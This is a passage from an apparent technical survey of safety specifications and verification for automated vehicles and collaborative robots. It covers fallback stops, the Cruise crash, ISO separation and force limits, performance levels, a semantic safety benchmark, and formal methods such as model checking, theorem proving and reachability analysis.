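where $r_{\text{stopped}}$ is the risk per minute of standing there and $T$ is the number of minutes until someone moves the car. Suppose, with invented figures in millionths of a serious injury, that stopping in the lane has a risk of 1 plus 20 per minute, and that crossing to the shoulder with a weakened sensor has a risk of 50 plus 1 per minute. If help takes half an hour, the lane scores 601 and the shoulder 80. If the fault clears itself within a minute, the lane is the better choice, at 21 against 51. The two are equal at about two and a half minutes, so the right place to stop depends partly on how fast the operator can send someone.

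### A way out at every moment

A good stopping place is no use if the car can't reach it when something breaks. The specification therefore has to cover ordinary driving too, and require that a way out always exists. Computation tree logic has a compact formula for this:

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\;\text{acceptable stop}$$

or "however events unfold, at every moment ($\mathbf{AG}$), there is some continuation in which the car eventually reaches an acceptable stop ($\mathbf{EF}$)". This is too weak for traffic, because "some continuation" may be one in which every other driver kindly makes room. A stronger version is

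$$\square\;\exists m\;\forall w\;\;\text{safe stop}(m, w)$$

or "always, there is a manoeuvre $m$ that brings the car to an acceptable stop without a collision, whatever other road users do ($w$) within the stated assumptions".

A planner can maintain this condition with one rule. Every plan consists of a short stretch of driving followed by a complete stop, and the car may adopt a new plan only after checking that its stop is acceptable too. (The check involves calculating where everyone else could be, which is a subject in itself.)

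Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and replans every half second. In each plan, the car holds its speed for half a second, then brakes at 4 m/s². A railway crossing begins 45 metres ahead, and a queue of traffic beyond it leaves the car no room to clear the tracks.

| Time | Where the proposed plan would stop | Check | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35.6 m ahead | Passes | Adopts it and drives on |
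| 0.5 s | 43.1 m ahead | Passes | Adopts it and drives on |
| 1 s | 50.6 m ahead, on the crossing | Fails | Brakes as its current plan provides, and stops at 43.1 m |

When the check fails at one second, the car uses its stored emergency manoeuvre, which has already passed the check. It does the same if the planning software crashes or takes too long. The car may still avoid a full stop. Half a second later it is still doing 13 m/s, and if the queue has moved by then, the planner can propose a plan that crosses the tracks and stops on the far side. Once the car is on the tracks, its stored emergency manoeuvre is to keep going.

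If the first plan ends in an acceptable stop and every later plan must pass the same check, the car always has an acceptable stop available, as long as the assumptions behind it hold. A stored stop that relies on 4 m/s² of braking will not work on unexpected ice. A stored stop that depends on the main computer will also fail if that computer is at fault, so the equipment that carries out the stop needs its own power and control.

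Stored plans also help only partly in the deer case. The car can follow a path to the shoulder that it checked before losing its sensors, but the check goes out of date within seconds, as soon as another car could have moved into the gap.

Most of the difficulty is in defining "acceptable". If only a stop on the shoulder is acceptable, the car can never enter a street without one. If a stop in any lane is acceptable, the requirement permits almost everything the Stanford essay objects to. A workable definition must treat a stop in the lane as acceptable only when the road or the vehicle's mechanical condition rules out anything better.

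### Moving between states of risk

A planner that keeps one stop in reserve is suited to a single emergency, but several problems often occur at once, such as a low battery in bad weather with an obstacle ahead. Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, models these combinations as a map of states. Each possible cause of trouble is inactive, active, or mitigated, or has led to a mishap. An "endangerment" is an action that moves the system to a state of higher risk, and a "mitigation" moves it to one of lower risk. A low battery might go from inactive to active, then to mitigated when the car switches off what it doesn't need, and back to inactive after a recharge.

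Ten causes with four phases each could combine into about a million states. In Gleirscher's example, 7,128 of these states are reachable, with 51,984 transitions between them. Engineers limit the number by adding constraints, such as the rule that a near-collision must precede a collision. If they follow only the steps that lead directly into danger, 112 states remain.

In this model, a state is safe if the probability of reaching a hazardous state from it is below a budget $b$. The same test applies to a stationary vehicle. The engineer aims to prove that an effective mitigation strategy exists throughout the map, and looks for loops in which a mitigation causes a new danger that needs another mitigation. Gleirscher gives the example of a car that runs low on fuel while overtaking. An emergency stop deals with the fuel problem but leaves the car halted, possibly in the overtaking lane, where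 it faces different risks.

The risk budget is the weak point, because comparing a state with $b$ requires predicting the risk in each driving situation, and Gleirscher describes the work as only a first step towards such predictions. The map also contains only the causes that engineers thought to include, and a car can respond only to the ones it detects.

### The Cruise crash

In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. In Koopman and Widen's account, the robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person along. The pedestrian ended up pinned almost entirely under the rear of the robotaxi.

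The proposed "expected" condition did not account for the harm that pulling over could do to someone already touching the car. It would have required the manoeuvre, since neither the road nor the car's mechanical parts prevented it and any sensible hierarchy places the roadside above a live lane. In Gleirscher's terms, pulling over was an endangerment because "person under the vehicle" was active, but the software had not detected this and treated the move as a mitigation. Gleirscher's example suggests "emergency stop" and "limp home" as possible next actions after a collision, and the difference between them was decisive here.

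Koopman and Widen reject the company's attempt to portray the crash as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. The initial impact may have been hard to avoid, though they think more defensive driving might have helped. But any driver who has just hit someone should find out where that person is before moving.

The UN draft's rule that a vehicle must stay put after a collision, unless a road safety agent directs it to move, would have kept the robotaxi where it was. In temporal logic the rule is roughly

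$$\square\big(\text{stopped after collision} \rightarrow (\text{stationary}\;\mathcal{W}\;\text{released})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{W}$, "weak until", means that the car stays stationary until someone releases it, or for ever if nobody does. Requiring a person to release the car is safer than letting the ADS resume when it detects nobody nearby, since the robotaxi in San Francisco had lost track of the pedestrian. The price is that a car with a scraped bumper may sit in a live lane. A driver coming round a bend at 30 m/s with 60 metres of visibility, who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s², would hit it at about 79 km/h. Stopped on a railway crossing, the car would be worse off still, because a train doing 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost 400 metres.

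### Stranded robotaxis

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may have reduced its own risk of crashing, and the J3016 definition covers only that risk. But the stop endangers whoever is waiting for the fire engine. Suppose a stranded car blocks a street for ten minutes, an emergency vehicle needs that street in one out of every 200 ten-minute periods, and the delay causes a death one time in 1,000. Each stranding then causes 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths on average, as many as about 15 hours of average American driving.

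These invented odds would be worse in some places than in others. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, Koopman and Widen count 11 around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency services in the country. BSI's 2023 definition suits such cases better because it refers to the risk of "a collision or other loss".

A shared cause can also strand many vehicles at once. In one case, a concert reportedly stranded many cars by overloading the mobile network, even though it was not on the street where they stopped. Each car, taken alone, had arguably reached a minimal risk condition. The harm came from many cars doing so at once, which a condition written for a single vehicle does not account for. If 20 robotaxis each spent half an hour stranded per 1,000 hours, independently, ten of them would practically never be stuck at the same time.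 If they all depend on the same network, it happens as often as that network fails. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen in an earthquake, which could cut both communications and traffic signals just when emergency crews most need clear streets.

Operators can treat strandings as a separate safety metric, as Waymo does in its release criteria. Regulators have only made proposals so far. NHTSA's list of possible topics for new voluntary guidance includes interactions with emergency responders, behaviour after a crash and remote assistance. In October 2026 the UK suggested that the UN group consider requirements for how an ADS should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. Such a requirement could mean that every car in a fleet that depends on a mobile network must be able to move off the road without a connection.

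## How are limits set for robots that work near people?

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has a simpler fallback than a car because it can usually stop where it is without being hit by traffic. Manufacturers traditionally kept people away from such arms with fences. Collaborative robots, or "cobots", share a workspace with people, so they need limits on how close the arm may come to a person, how fast it may move and how hard it may touch them. For industrial robots, international standards set these limits with formulas and tables.

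### ISO 10218 and collaborative work

The main standard, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers. Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with a gripper, workpieces and safeguards to do a particular job. The 2011 edition did not deal with cobots, so in 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force, pressure and speed. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions and finds that the new Part 2 includes part of the specification. The formula for separation distance is now in a normative annex, which integrators must follow to comply. The method for measuring contact force and pressure is in an informative annex, which only gives guidance.

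Part 2 of the R15.06 standard has grown from 72 pages to 223, according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*. The new edition also defines a "collaborative application", which is a more useful term than "collaborative robot" because an arm that is harmless when it hands someone a sponge is dangerous when it hands them a blade.

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, summarise the four ways of working beside a robot that ISO/TS 15066 describes:

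- **Monitored stop:** the robot keeps its power but does not move while a person is in the shared space.
- **Hand guiding:** the robot moves only when the operator guides it.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot adapts its speed to the person's distance and stops before they can meet.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch a person, but only within set limits.

IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, counts three types of collaboration in the 2025 edition, which now lists the monitored stop as a general safety function.

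### The protective separation distance

Suppose a person walks straight towards a moving robot. The robot takes a time $T_r$ to react and another $T_s$ to brake to a standstill, and the person keeps walking throughout. If $v_h$ is the person's speed and $v_r$ is the robot's, the gap that keeps them apart until the robot has stopped is

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + C + Z$$

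The first term is the distance the person walks. The second is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and the third is its stopping distance under steady braking, when its average speed is half its initial speed. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while a robot moves towards them at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.64 metres before the robot stops. The robot travels 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.20 metres of allowances, the required distance is 1.09 metres. The table shows how this distance changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

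| Assumption | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Allowances | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Reaction takes 0.2 s | 0.80 m | 0.35 m | 0.20 m | 1.35 m |
| Brakes half as strong | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 1.72 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| Person moves at 0.8 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 0.77 m |

The person covers more ground than the robot in every row, so slowing the robot helps mostly by giving the person less time to walk. This worst case assumes that the person never slows down, which makes it harsher than the one in the RSS rules for cars, where a driver may assume that other people will behave reasonably.

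The required separation therefore depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. ISO 13855, a general standard for positioning safeguards, sets this speed at 1.6 m/s, with 2 m/s for a reaching hand. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. With steady braking, the paper's values give a separation of about 0.35 metres, which would rise to about 0.53 metres for a person walking at 1.6 m/s. The researchers also measured the total time the robot spent inside the required distance. This measure is useful for comparing controller settings, but ISO/TS 15066 does not allow the robot to be closer than the required distance for any length of time.

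Engineers can also turn the formula round to find how fast the robot may move at the present distance $S$. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the result as

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(S - C)} \;-\; a_s T_r - v_h$$

where $a_s$ is the robot's braking rate and $C$ now stands for all the allowances. In the example, $a_s$ is 3.3 m/s². The robot may move at 1 m/s when the person is 1.09 metres away and at 0.38 m/s when they are 0.6 metres away. At 0.36 metres it must already have stopped.

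Many robot cells use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops if someone enters the inner field. Between the two boundaries, its speed limit rises linearly with the person's distance, from zero to normal speed. If the boundaries are at 0.36 and 1.09 metres, a person at 0.6 metres limits the robot to 0.33 m/s, slightly below what the exact formula permits. The linear limit is conservative everywhere between the boundaries because the exact curve lies above it. The paper also suggests better fields based on camera recordings of where workers spend their time. These recordings can show that a cell wastes floor space, but they provide no evidence about a visitor who walks in from an unusual direction.

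A robot that compares its present distance from a person with a fixed minimum can still come too close, because the gap keeps shrinking while the robot brakes. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the controller predicts the smallest distance that would occur during a stop. This prediction also accounts for the person's acceleration, whereas the classical method assumes a constant approach speed.

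Heat, wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor can also lengthen the robot's reaction or stopping time. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the formula requires a separation of 1.90 metres, so a person 2 metres away has 10 centimetres to spare. When the paper recalculates for worse operating conditions, the same person is 0.86 metres too close because the required distance has grown to 2.86 metres. An integrator who measured the stopping time only once, on a new robot with an empty gripper, could miss this increase.

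### How hard may a robot touch someone?

A person and a robot can't stay a metre apart if they have to hold the same part. Power and force limiting permits contact but sets maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. Force and pressure need separate limits because even a modest force can produce high pressure through a sharp edge. ISO/TS 15066 limits lasting contact with a hand to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The same force applied through an edge with an area of a quarter of a square centimetre produces 560 N/cm², well above the specification's pressure limits for any part of the hand.

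The limit on force becomes a limit on speed if engineers treat the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$. Compressing it to a force $F$ takes an energy of $F^2/2k$, which comes from the collision. With effective masses $m_r$ for the robot and $m_h$ for the body part, the highest permitted speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. It allows twice as much force when contact is brief and the hand is free to recoil as it does when contact is lasting. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could then hit a free hand at up to 1.36 m/s. A hand against a table cannot recoil, so the limit for lasting contact applies and the permitted speed falls to about 0.16 m/s, or lower once the engineer accounts for the motors continuing to push. The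 integrator therefore has to find every place where the arm could trap somebody.

The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until each person began to feel pain. ISO/TS 15066 uses the 75th percentile of the readings, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at a lower pressure, though pain usually begins well before injury. Healthy adults are also a poor guide to older workers, people with fragile skin, and children, who could be exposed if a robot with these limits were used in a home. The force limits come from other studies, and treating a body part as a spring with one stiffness is a simplification. An integrator can check the result by measuring impacts with an instrument that imitates the body region, but the instrument relies on the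 same assumptions about stiffness.

### Performance levels

All these limits depend on equipment that detects people and stops the robot. ISO 13849-1, a general machinery standard, gives such a safety function a performance level (PL) based on how often it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that would stop it from protecting someone. The last column assumes 2,000 hours of use a year and the highest permitted failure rate.

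| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | Below 10⁻⁴ | 18% |
| PL b | Below 10⁻⁵ | 2% |
| PL c | Below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% |
| PL d | Below 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% |
| PL e | Below 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% |

These are limits on failures, and a failure injures someone only if they then come within reach. But a robot has many safety functions. Part 1 of ISO 10218 now requires more than 20, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. If 20 functions each failed 10⁻⁶ times an hour, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in a year would be about 4%.

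The older edition required PL d and a "category 3" design, which keeps working after any single fault and usually has two independent channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains that category 3 is no longer mandatory if the calculated failure rate is low enough, and raises the question of whether robots will now have single-channel safety systems. A second channel offers some protection when the calculation is wrong, so the change makes safety depend more on the accuracy of the failure data.

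The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Class I robots have at most 10 kilograms of moving mass, move no faster than 250 millimetres per second and exert at most 50 newtons. Their safety functions usually need only PL b, which allows a failure rate ten times that of PL d. The higher rate is acceptable because a small, slow arm does less harm when its safety function fails.

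A performance level does not cover wrong decisions by equipment that works as designed. A PL d scanner set to detect legs at ankle height will miss an arm that reaches across a bench, however reliable its electronics are. Car makers treat the same problem as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. This gap in coverage grows as software makes more of the decisions about what counts as a person or a danger.

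### Choosing the response to each hazard

Stopping the robot whenever anyone comes near is safe but slow. Gleirscher and Calinescu developed a method for choosing less disruptive responses. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) extends it to working code. Its case study is a work cell at a British company, where an operator exchanges parts with a robot arm that feeds a spot welder. A laser range finder detects people near the welder, and a light barrier detects anyone who reaches across the workbench.

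The researchers describe the cell as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the cell's possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of each outcome. They add the hazards using the same kind of risk states as in Gleirscher's map for vehicles. Software then generates the possible responses, including how the robot resumes work afterwards, and calculates which combinations give the best trade-offs between risk, productivity and nuisance to the operator. The table shows some of the results, in arbitrary units.

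| Operator at the workbench | Operator inside the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Limit force | Adapt speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller produces 39% more than one that always stops, and about 20% less than is possible without any controller. (The paper reports 25%, which does not match its own figures.) The second row seems to offer the best balance of productivity and risk. The third row's productivity is 15% higher, but its risk is more than seven times as high.

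In a related model, the probability of avoiding an accident, averaged over different starting states, rose from 87% without a controller to about 97% with one. From the worst starting state, it was 63% with or without the controller. These figures are not accident rates per hour, and they depend on probabilities that Gleirscher and Calinescu did not measure and call "best guesses". In the 2020 version, the operator has a 10% chance of entering the cell at a dangerous moment, the range finder has a 5% chance of missing the person, and an unhandled hazard has a 20% chance of leading to a mishap. The product is one mishap in 1,000 opportunities by that route, and doubling any one of the probabilities would double it. The later paper argues that its ranking of controllers depends more on which activities are riskier than on exact values, which is reasonable for choosing a design but not for claiming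 an accident rate.

The team translated one controller into code and ran 100 tests in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, all of which passed. But when a second operator walked up to the welder while the first was at the workbench, the controller did not warn the second operator or switch off the welder. The model included only one operator, who had to leave the workbench before entering the cell, and the code was correct under those assumptions.

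The slowest control cycle took about 40 milliseconds, during which a person walks 6 centimetres. The reaction time in the separation formula should therefore include this delay. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) addresses whether the code matches the verified model. Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues apply the method to a mobile robot in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*.

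### Mobile robots and humanoids

ISO 10218 covers robots in factories, and its published scope (ISO, 2025) excludes service robots, household products and any place open to the public. It also excludes hazards from the movement of a platform that carries a robot arm, even in a factory. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable devices that assist movement, and machines that carry people. Its revision extends the scope to service robots in general. The maker of a servant robot cannot assume a fenced cell or trained adults, so it has to consider children, pets and people who cannot move out of the way.

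A rule that tells a mobile robot when to stop must account for its stopping distance. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a supervisor for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They wrote this requirement in structured English, translated it into temporal logic and verified that the supervising program obeys it. But any moving robot travels some distance before it stops. A hypothetical robot moving at 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², would need about 11 centimetres. It could stop within 5 centimetres only from below about 0.3 m/s. The rule therefore prevents collisions only in combination with a speed limit.

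An industrial arm can stop by locking its brakes and cutting the power, but a humanoid robot that did so in mid-step would fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. The curtain can use components that reach performance level (PL) e, but the paper claims no performance level for the whole system because it has no validated failure rate for the robot's own reaction.

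With an approach speed of 1.6 m/s and a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, the formula in ISO 13855 gives a distance of

$$S = 1.6\,T + 0.128\ \text{m}$$

where $T$ is the total stopping time. If the robot stops in half a second, the curtain must be 0.93 metres away. If it needs 1.5 seconds to finish a step and steady itself, the distance is 2.53 metres. A humanoid that is itself walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s would need up to 3.28 metres. The paper measures stopping times and uses the worst, but a longer one may turn up in a posture that nobody tested.

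In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Such a standard has to define an acceptable way to stop a robot that could fall if switched off. Kneeling or sitting down in a controlled way might qualify, but both take time and space.

### When the rule is a sentence

A household robot directed by a language model may have to follow a rule such as "do not put people at risk". Suppose someone asks it to tidy the kitchen, and it puts a bottle of bleach beside the orange juice. It has touched nobody, moved slowly and had no faults, so it has kept to every limit on separation, force and failure rate. The danger comes from what the objects are and how people use them. Researchers call this kind of problem semantic safety.

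*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can recognise undesirable behaviour in scenes described in text or shown in images. Some of the scenes are derived from hospital injury reports. The researchers also generate "constitutions", lists of written rules that a model must apply. They have models describe undesirable situations, write rules against them and summarise the rules, rather than starting from a few general laws. An automatic process then looks for cases that a rule handles badly and amends the rule. For example, a ban on touching knives would need amending for a robot that has to cook.

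The best result was 84.3% agreement with human judgements, using a generated constitution. ASIMOV-2.0, which followed in September 2025, adds generated videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe, and tests whether models detect the change in time to intervene.

To convert a benchmark score into injuries per hour, the unit used for risk limits, a developer needs to know how often the robot faces a dangerous choice and how often a wrong choice hurts someone. Suppose a robot faces one such choice an hour, gets 15.7% of them wrong, and seriously injures someone in one out of 10,000 wrong choices. It would cause 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour, or about one every 64,000 hours. With the same score, a robot in a home with a toddler might face ten such choices an hour and cause ten times as many injuries.

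Even this calculation assumes that the model errs as often in the home as on the benchmark. The benchmark's questions are not a random sample of what a particular robot will meet, and developers who know the questions can train a model to do well on them. An overall percentage also counts a misplaced cushion the same as bleach in a drinking glass. A model that correctly answers that bleach does not belong beside juice may still fail to recognise the bottle when the robot is holding it.

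Better scores still matter, because a model that fails easy questions is unfit to control a robot. Developers can also put conventional limits on speed and force underneath the model, so that a bad decision at least leads to slow, gentle movement. For the bleach, they need narrower rules that software can check, such as never moving a container whose label the robot cannot read. That rule would leave much of the kitchen untidied, and it would fail if the robot misread a label.

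## How can a design be proved, or forced, to meet its specification?

Once a rule is precise enough for software to check, a developer can try to prove that a design always obeys it. If the design is too complicated for that, the developer can add a simpler program that takes over whenever the design is about to break the rule. A proof covers every situation that a mathematical model allows, whereas tests cover only a sample of the situations a vehicle might meet. But the developer has to assume that nothing left out of the model would make the vehicle break the rule.

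### Model checking

A model checker takes a description of the system, given as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and a property written in temporal logic. It explores every state the system can reach, including some a human tester might never think to try. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. Suppose a car must eventually stop after its radar fails, but passengers have a "resume" button. The checker might return an endless loop in which the car brakes, a passenger presses the button and the car drives on.

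The guarantee covers everything the model can do, however unlikely. The main difficulty is the number of states, since 30 yes-or-no variables already have more than a billion combinations. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so engineers have to divide them into ranges or leave them out.

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker on the program that supervises their nuclear inspection robot, which must stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. They replaced the laser scanner with randomly generated reports and checked the program's "beliefs", the facts it currently takes to be true. The checker confirmed that whenever the program believes the robot is too close to something, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. But the program adds the second belief itself right after sending the stop command, so the property would hold even if the motors did not respond to the command.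 The tool also could not handle explicit deadlines, so they replaced "immediately" in the requirement with "eventually" in the proof.

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each step. Suppose that in each second after a sensor fails, it recovers with probability 90%, stays failed with probability 9%, and causes a crash with probability 1%. The probability $p$ of a crash before recovery satisfies

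$$p = 0.01 + 0.09\,p$$

so $p$ is about 1.1%. A checker solves a large system of such equations. One of the case studies that Luckcuck and colleagues list uses a checker called PRISM on a swarm of foraging robots. If the system can choose between actions, the checker can find the best or worst choices, which is how software designed the controller for the spot-welding cell. The answer is exact for the model but, as in that case, depends on the probabilities that engineers supply.

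### Theorem proving

A theorem prover works with formulas instead of individual states, so a single proof can cover every speed, distance and braking rate. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) applies the prover KeYmaera X to a feature that drives a car within its lane. KeYmaera X handles systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

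In their design, the main driving software can be anything, including a neural network. It requests an acceleration, and a small safety controller decides whether to allow it. The controller checks that the car could still stop before a critical position, such as a stop line, after one more control cycle. If so, it passes the request on. If not, it brakes as hard as it can. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $T$ the longest possible cycle, $a$ the highest acceleration that the main software may request and $b$ the emergency braking rate. The first of five versions intervenes when the remaining distance is less than

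$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

which is the RSS formula for a stationary obstacle, with the cycle as the response time.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. In this case, the invariant is that the remaining distance is at least $v^2/2b$, the distance the car needs to brake to a standstill. The prover shows that the invariant holds at the start, that no control cycle can break it, and that a car that satisfies it is never moving at or beyond the critical position. The result therefore holds for any number of cycles. The researchers had to find the invariant themselves.

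They found an error when they tried to make the controller less cautious. The third version uses the acceleration that the main software requests instead of the highest it could request. Substituting the requested acceleration into the formula gives the wrong distance if the car stops partway through a cycle. Suppose, with an exaggerated cycle of one second, that a car is moving at 1 m/s, the main software asks it to brake at 2 m/s² and emergency braking is 5 m/s². The car will stop after half a second, having travelled 25 centimetres. In the formula, the car reverses for the other half-second, so the required distance comes out as only 10 centimetres. If the stop line were 15 centimetres away, the safety controller would approve the request and the car would overshoot the line by 10 centimetres.

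Selvaraj and colleagues fixed the formula by treating this case separately, and the proof then succeeded. They point out that the faulty version would have passed if they had modeled the car only at the end of each cycle. A simulation that records data once per cycle could miss the error for the same reason.

They also proved that the third version never intervenes earlier than the first, whatever the parameters. At 15 m/s, with a cycle of 0.1 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and emergency braking of 6 m/s², the first version intervenes at 20.8 metres. If the main software is already braking at 2 m/s², the third intervenes at 19.7 metres.

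The assumptions behind the proof become requirements for the rest of the car. The main software must keep its requests within the stated limits, and the brakes must deliver the braking that the safety controller commands. The car must not roll backwards, so the ODD may have to exclude steep, slippery roads. The most demanding requirement is that the critical position always leaves enough room to brake. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, there isn't enough room, and the theorem does not apply.

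### Reachable sets and online verification

Software can check each plan while the car is driving, as an alternative to proving the design safe in advance. It calculates each nearby road user's reachable set, meaning everywhere they could be at each moment of the next few seconds. The calculation uses their measured positions and speeds, the possible measurement errors, a map, and assumed limits on how people and vehicles can move. If the car's planned path never overlaps these sets, it cannot collide with anyone who stays within the assumed limits. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated the approach in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

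The assumed limits strongly affect how far a pedestrian is predicted to move. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s² and walk no faster than 2 m/s. Under those limits alone, someone standing at the kerb could move up to 0.3 metres in one second and 2.7 metres in three. Raising the acceleration limit to the 2 m/s² used in the RSS example would increase the three-second distance to 5 metres.

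The sets grow so quickly that they soon block almost any plan. Pek and Althoff avoid this problem by using the stored emergency manoeuvres described earlier, so the software has to verify only the first part of the plan and the fallback that follows it. The software finds the last moment at which the car could still escape by braking or swerving, and starts the fallback there.

A gentle fallback is more comfortable but harder to verify. Halving the braking rate from 4 to 2 m/s² doubles a car's stopping time, so the software must predict further ahead. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between harsh fallbacks and overly cautious driving.

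Computing time is another constraint. In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), a proof for one planned path among six other vehicles took 64 seconds, far too slow for use in traffic. Pek and Althoff simplify the problem by planning lengthwise and sideways movement separately, and their checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds in three test scenarios. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a rough calculation and refine it if there is time. The rough calculation overestimates where other traffic could be, so it may reject a safe plan but should not accept an unsafe one.

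Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In some of them, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. When the car drove at a foam dummy vehicle, the verification software took over and stopped the car just in front of it. In other tests, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian and a simulated car that cut in and braked. The car stayed safe in every experiment, though the traffic was much simpler than on a real street.

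They therefore also analysed recordings of four human-driven trips through dense traffic around Munich, treating the driver's actions as the plan to be verified. On the trip with the most interventions, the software verified the plan in 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.36%) and would have started the fallback in the other 101. At that rate, a trip of average length, about 23 minutes, would include about 23 seconds of intervention.

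| Why the software would have intervened | Checks |
|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Unjustified: right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 |
| Unjustified: the planner's solver failed to find a fallback | 14 |
| Unjustified: a vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 |

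Slightly more than half the interventions were unnecessary. The longest of these lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. But the software never braked on these trips, so the recordings don't show how the drivers behind would have reacted.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys traffic rules. Like RSS, this is a guarantee about who causes a crash. In recorded critical situations, the car executed only safe plans, even when its main planner ignored all other traffic.

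### Control barrier functions

A safety controller that brakes fully only at the last moment is safe but unpleasant. A control barrier function makes the car respond earlier and more smoothly. The engineer defines a safety margin $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region, then limits how fast $h$ may shrink. This limit tightens as $h$ approaches zero, so the car must slow its approach as it nears the boundary.

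Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, is 30 metres from a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 6 m/s². A suitable margin is the distance $d$ to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6} = 30 - 18.75 = 11.25\ \text{m}$$

This is the same quantity that Selvaraj and colleagues keep from falling below zero in their proof. If the car brakes at rate $u$, the margin changes at the rate

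$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v\,u}{6}$$

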